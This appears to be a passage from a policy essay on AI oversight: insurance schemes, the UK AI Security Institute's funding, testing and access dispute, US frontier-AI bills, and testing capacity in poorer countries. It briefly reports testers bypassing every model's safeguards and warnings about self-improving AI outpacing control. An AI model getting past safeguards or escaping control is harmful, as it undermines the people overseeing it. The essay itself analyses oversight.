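An ordinary insurer answers to its shareholders, who want premiums to exceed claims. This gives it a reason to prevent harms it would have to pay for, but not harms that nobody can successfully sue over. If a model slowly weakens local news or helps a government watch its critics, the victims may be unable to prove who caused the harm. The insurer will probably ignore such harms, even serious ones.

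A mutual has a different weakness, because the developers it insures would own it and vote for its board. Trout favours a mutual because its owners share an interest in avoiding disasters. They could agree on strict rules to protect the industry's reputation, or on lenient ones to keep premiums low and releases frequent. People who might suffer from an accident would have no vote. A law could reserve board seats for members of the public and for large customers, such as hospitals, that an accident might harm.

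Public officials already supervise insurers by checking that they can pay their claims, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This protects victims from an insurer that runs out of money, but officials do not learn from it whether the insurer has set sensible conditions for training a model.

The public would also have trouble contesting an insurer's decisions, since insurance contracts and inspection reports are normally private. A developer that thinks its premium is unfair can complain or look for another insurer, although it couldn't switch under a compulsory scheme with only one supplier. A water company worried about an insured model might not learn which precautions the policy required. A law that made insurance compulsory could also require the insurer to publish its conditions and send its inspection reports to a regulator.

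Trout acknowledges the risk that private oversight will discourage governments from building their own, but argues that the two can support each other. In one case, INPO got a nuclear plant owner's top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator, which could revoke the company's licence. An AI insurer could cancel the policy of a developer that ignored its warnings, but this would stop the developer only if a law required developers to have insurance to operate and someone enforced it.

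## Building capacity inside government

A law that makes developers buy insurance or hire auditors needs officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one, but few governments employ anyone who has tested a frontier model. Britain employs more than 100 technical specialists at its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. But the institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, and in September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to stop sending it new ones.

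### How Britain built its institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first major summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments need their own technical expertise to act responsibly on a technology moving as fast as AI, and that what they learned about the models would then inform the rules. Britain therefore hired the experts first, and three years later it still has no law that entitles them to examine models.

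In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute concentrates on serious risks with security implications. The technology secretary told Parliament that its work does not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of the department handle. This focus helps a small staff get more done, but it also means that someone who loses out on a job because of biased software cannot expect help from Britain's best AI testers.

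By its own account, the AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year and has priority use of public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. It also has more than £15 million to give other researchers in grants. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that were spread evenly over four years, for example, it would add £30 million a year to the institute's budget, an increase of about 45 percent. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people.

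The institute pays less than AI companies do, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that it has still been effective at bringing technical talent into government. One attraction is probably that its staff see unreleased models from several competing developers, which nobody at a single developer can do. The staff's findings also go directly to senior ministers.

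### What the institute has found

Developers give the institute access to a model before release, and its staff try to make the model do dangerous things. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than a signed commitment, because the staff found problems before the public had the model. But the number of vulnerabilities means little without information on how serious they were and how many the developers fixed.

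The institute also publishes trends across many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, though this was becoming harder. They needed about ten minutes to find a method that worked on a wide range of harmful biology requests for one model, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A government that can measure this can tell which developer's safeguards are improving without relying on the developer's own claims.

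Testing is expensive, and in July 2026 the institute warned that developers and officials may underestimate a model's hacking ability if they spend too little on computing when they test it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. In 10 attempts, it has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^10). In 200 attempts, the chance is 98 percent. A tester who stopped after 10 attempts would probably report that the model couldn't break in, even though a criminal who paid for 200 would probably succeed.

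As a hypothetical example, if each attempt costs £50, 200 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost £1 million per model. CAISSI's whole budget would pay for about seven such tests a year.

The institute's advice can also influence policy. In late November 2026 its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them.

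Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He said he wanted the G20 to agree on AI safety when Britain leads the group in 2027, and his principles included independent verification. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Most heads of government have no specialists of their own to check what they are told in such a call.

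### Seventeen days without new models

The institute's access depends on the goodwill of developers and, as became clear in September 2026, on the White House. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

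A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. By then, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from all but American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic twice did not submit a model within a month.

The administration later reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarised (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

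The American argument has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking endangers anyone who has not yet fixed their software, and each additional organisation that holds it gives thieves another place to steal it from. But the British testers have a record of finding flaws before release, so sending them the model at the same time as the American agencies would probably have made American users safer too, provided the institute could keep the model secure.

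In research on weak states, Börzel thought that a foreign government could pressure companies when the local one was too weak to do so. In this episode, a foreign government did the opposite and pressured companies to cooperate less with a local overseer. A country that relies on foreign companies for information also depends on their government to let them share it.

Parliament could make testing, which is now voluntary, a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer could respond by launching in Britain a few months late, and the British market is much smaller than the European one. The US government could also forbid its companies to comply. A British law would therefore work best if it matched the EU's, so that a developer that refused testing would lose access to both markets.

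### Experts from the companies they test

Several of the institute's leaders used to work for AI companies. Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. In September 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

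Governments have good reason to hire former employees of AI developers, who know which internal records exist, how staff choose the results they report, and which safety measures tend to slip before a launch. The FAA's engineers missed the danger in Boeing's software partly because they no longer knew what to ask. A government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have to learn all this from scratch while the industry kept changing.

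Staff moving from government to developers create a greater risk of capture than staff moving the other way. Recruits from developers may share their former colleagues' assumptions, such as what counts as an acceptable risk, but a manager can balance them with people from universities or the intelligence services, and UK AISI has hired from both. An official who hopes to join a developer has a personal reason to avoid annoying it. For example, if an official earning £120,000 hopes to move to a developer next year for £400,000, a manager can't easily tell whether that prospect has made the official's test reports milder.

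Governments can require officials to wait before joining a company they have tested, but a long unpaid wait would put off the people they want to recruit. Paying officials while they wait would solve much of this problem. If 20 specialists earning £120,000 left each year and the government paid each of them for six months, it would spend £1.2 million a year, less than 2 percent of the institute's budget.

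Little evidence shows either way whether former industry staff have softened the institute's work. The institute has published unwelcome findings, including that its testers could get past every system's safeguards. The letter to Burnham is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Anthropic's chief executive has also warned that AI is advancing too fast, and a company that wanted slower competitors could welcome such a letter.

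Company resources may threaten independence more than former company employees do. Alongside the institute's new money, Britain promised £100 million for a national laboratory to protect against biological threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in resources. If they give the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the total. The companies could stop giving if the laboratory criticized them, while a former employee has no such continuing power over a company's critics. The government could reduce this risk by getting the companies to commit the resources several years in advance, with no right to withdraw them over a finding they dislike.

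### What American proposals would add

Britain built up expertise and funding before legal powers. The American proposals of 2026 differ widely in which parts of government capacity they would strengthen. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres to assess models under Trump's executive order. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the federal testing centre a permanent place in law. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out a plan with stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December.

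| Proposal | Legal power | Information | Expertise, money and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | None added; review stays voluntary | Only what developers submit | Research centres that developers do not fund |
| OpenAI | Compulsory tests, but no power to block a release | Test findings and regular outside assessments | Permanent funding, faster hiring and classified computing |
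| Amodei | Power to block risky training | Evaluators inside developers | Outside testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Evaluations | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators inside developers | New regulator in the Commerce Department |

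The Federation of American Scientists' plan would be the quickest to carry out. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already work for the Defense Department and have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they have little to gain from pleasing a developer. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

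These centres would be less independent of the government that funds them. A laboratory that depends on Pentagon contracts might find it awkward to clear an Anthropic model, given the Pentagon's dispute with the company, or to fail a model the military wanted to use. The Federation's other idea, public criteria for trusted partners, would help because outsiders could see when officials favoured an organisation that did not meet them. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, so a water company could work out in advance whether it qualified.

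OpenAI's plan would do more for the testing centre. The centre's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. The centre could hire quickly at competitive pay, as the government did for its semiconductor programme, and experts could join from industry for a limited time. Security agencies would lend it staff and share data on weapons. Once the centre was ready, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and decide for itself whether to release the model.

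The plan also requires regular assessments by organisations the centre has certified. These organisations would examine powerful models a company uses only internally, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This would partly fill the biggest gap in what the government knows, although the most capable internal models might still change between assessments.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, criticises the rule for letting a developer release a model without penalty if the centre misses its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models between them. A centre with enough staff for only two evaluations at a time would have had to let the third model go untested.

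OpenAI reasonably argues for a deadline, since a slow agency could otherwise delay useful products for months. But the law could extend the deadline automatically when several models arrive together, or make developers pay for extra testers when they submit more than the centre can handle. OpenAI is also right that a new agency should take on duties gradually, but its plan starts compulsory testing only when the centre has enough expertise. A Congress that disliked testing could postpone it forever by keeping the centre small. Setting a fixed start date, and funding the centre to meet it, would remove that incentive.

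Khan also worries that state laws could lapse before federal rules are ready to replace them. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks as the new federal system. Congress can do that in a day, but building the system could take years, and Illinois might lose its audits before the federal centre had certified any assessors. An easy remedy would be to keep each state law in force until the federal duty that replaces it has started. The three proposals in Congress avoid the problem because none of them would override stronger state laws.

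Her critique raises a more basic doubt about private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry that the government must first certify. The case for a government team is strong for model testing, where one team can gain experience across all the developers, but weaker for checking management records, where accountants already have the skills.

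Amodei's plan goes further than OpenAI's. Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Khan notes that Anthropic had already proposed in June letting the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests.

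Government evaluators inside a company would deal with the circularity that Kwon and Casper described, in which a regulator has to know about a secret model before it can demand the records. Evaluators who work there every day might hear about a training run before anyone writes a report on it. They would not be very expensive. Four evaluators at each of six developers, plus 24 analysts at headquarters, would cost about $19 million a year at $400,000 each, roughly twice CAISI's budget. The evaluators might come to identify with the company's staff, so the government would need to rotate them and occasionally send in a second team to repeat some of their checks.

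David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is natural when a leading company asks for rules that its rivals would also have to follow. Fixed costs such as risk assessments weigh more on small developers, so the charge fits them better than it fits a waiting period after a big jump in ability, which most burdens whoever is ahead. Congress could keep rules like the waiting period and exempt small companies from some of the requirements with fixed costs.

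The congressional proposals differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, and so before earning anything from it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards, the government might have to argue in each case what counts as dangerous. A company with good lawyers could keep that dispute in court for longer than its model stayed on the market.

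The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could then sue without depending on the regulator. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be around July 2028 even if it passed in January 2027. That leaves fairly little time to build an agency, even though the delay is long relative to the pace of AI development.

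Requiring approval before a model's release would take more expertise than any of the other proposals. An agency that had to rule on every advanced model with a staff like CAISI's would either hold up safe models or approve dangerous ones it had barely examined. Congress should therefore fund the agency before the approval requirement takes effect, or at the latest when it does.

### Countries without a frontier developer

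Most countries have no frontier developer, and their governments could not match the British institute's budget. In *The Differentiated Global South*, published by Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6 percent of the US number. They argue that poorer countries need practical abilities, such as evaluating models and controlling what public bodies buy, more than seats at international meetings.

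The number of data centres probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A regulator can test a model without its own data centre by renting computing power by the hour. But it needs people who know what to test, and a reason for the developer to cooperate.

Small countries can borrow much of the capacity to test models. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar institutes, often with British help, and some work together in an international network. If a thorough test costs £1 million and ten countries split the cost equally, each pays £100,000. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, one expensive shared test is worth more than ten cheap separate ones, because cheap tests tend to miss what a model can do.

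Other questions need local testing. A British test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is just as informative in Nairobi, but it cannot show whether the model gives safe medical advice in Swahili. A team of five or six people could test the medical advice and rely on other countries' tests for weapons risks. Cai and Guan recommend that countries recognise one another's testing tools, and that contracts with foreign suppliers let buyers switch to another. Even a health ministry with no expertise in frontier AI could refuse to buy any model that lacks a published safety test. OpenAI proposes a similar rule for American federal agencies.

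Shared testing depends on the countries with access sharing what they learn. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on models in June, and Britain's institute lost its early access for 17 days. A country that relied only on those two institutes would have learned little about the models released that September. Relying on several institutes with separate access would be safer, and the EU AI Office is the obvious third because it can legally demand access to a model.

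In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (2026), a project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues asked experts what stands in the way of cooperation. Their general survey had only 17 respondents, so the results are suggestive at best. Respondents rated companies lowest for qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, at 2.54 out of 5, and academic researchers highest, at 3.67. Few respondents worked for companies, although those who did rated companies hardly any higher than the others did.

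Respondents most often chose a lack of political priority as the main limit on their ability to prepare for AI's risks, followed by a lack of legal authority and money. In these experts' view, governments are as unwilling to prepare as they are unable. They thought countries could most easily cooperate on training, reporting incidents and agreeing on common names for risks. They were least hopeful about sharing computing power or details of advanced models, which are what testers need most.

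The Latin American respondents were more pessimistic. More than three-quarters saw the lack of a regional framework as a constraint, and over half rated the chance of common standards within two or three years at 2 out of 5. The percentages suggest that this group had about nine people. In interviews, they also pointed out that no group of countries in the region has the weight to copy the EU's AI Act.

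Singapore proposed a UN convention in September 2026. A treaty could in principle give small countries a legal right to receive test results they now get as a favour. But the United States would need to join, because most frontier developers are American. Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Willing countries could start with a smaller agreement to report serious incidents to one another, which matches what the Geneva respondents thought feasible.

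### Does private oversight delay public capacity?

Private oversight can give politicians a reason not to build an agency. If auditors are already checking the developers, a testing centre looks like an extra expense. Auditors also compete with the government for the same specialists. A person with the right skills can probably earn more working on one of the audits promised in the White House accord than working at CAISSI.

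Even a capable state can lose capacity by delegating oversight, as the FAA did when it handed so much of its work to Boeing. In Bangladesh, the Accord's factory safety work passed to another private body rather than to the labour ministry.

Britain and the United States both founded their testing centres in 2023, the year the big developers made their first voluntary promises to the White House. Those promises did not stop either government from starting to build its own capacity. The American centre has struggled since, but changes of president, name and director could explain this just as well as private oversight could.

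In Britain, private oversight has developed around the public institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention two firms, Apollo Research and Faculty AI, and report that companies and research groups checking AI systems support 12,500 jobs. They want the institute to make Inspect a common standard and help the government decide which firms are good enough to check critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. Ministers would have to widen the institute's remit for this, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

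The institute may also be slow to notice a firm's mistakes if it has trained the firm, supplied its software and helped to write the requirements the firm must meet. A flaw in Inspect would affect every firm that used it. The institute should at least test some models with different methods, so that its results can differ from the firms'.

Whether private work builds public capacity probably depends on how much of the work officials do themselves. Officials who spend three months on an audit team learn how to reach the conclusions they would otherwise only read in the auditor's report. If the six companies in the White House accord each accepted two government staff on their yearly audits, 12 officials a year would gain that experience. The companies would need assurances that their trade secrets would be protected, and the government would have to pay those officials enough to keep them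 once audit firms started offering them jobs.
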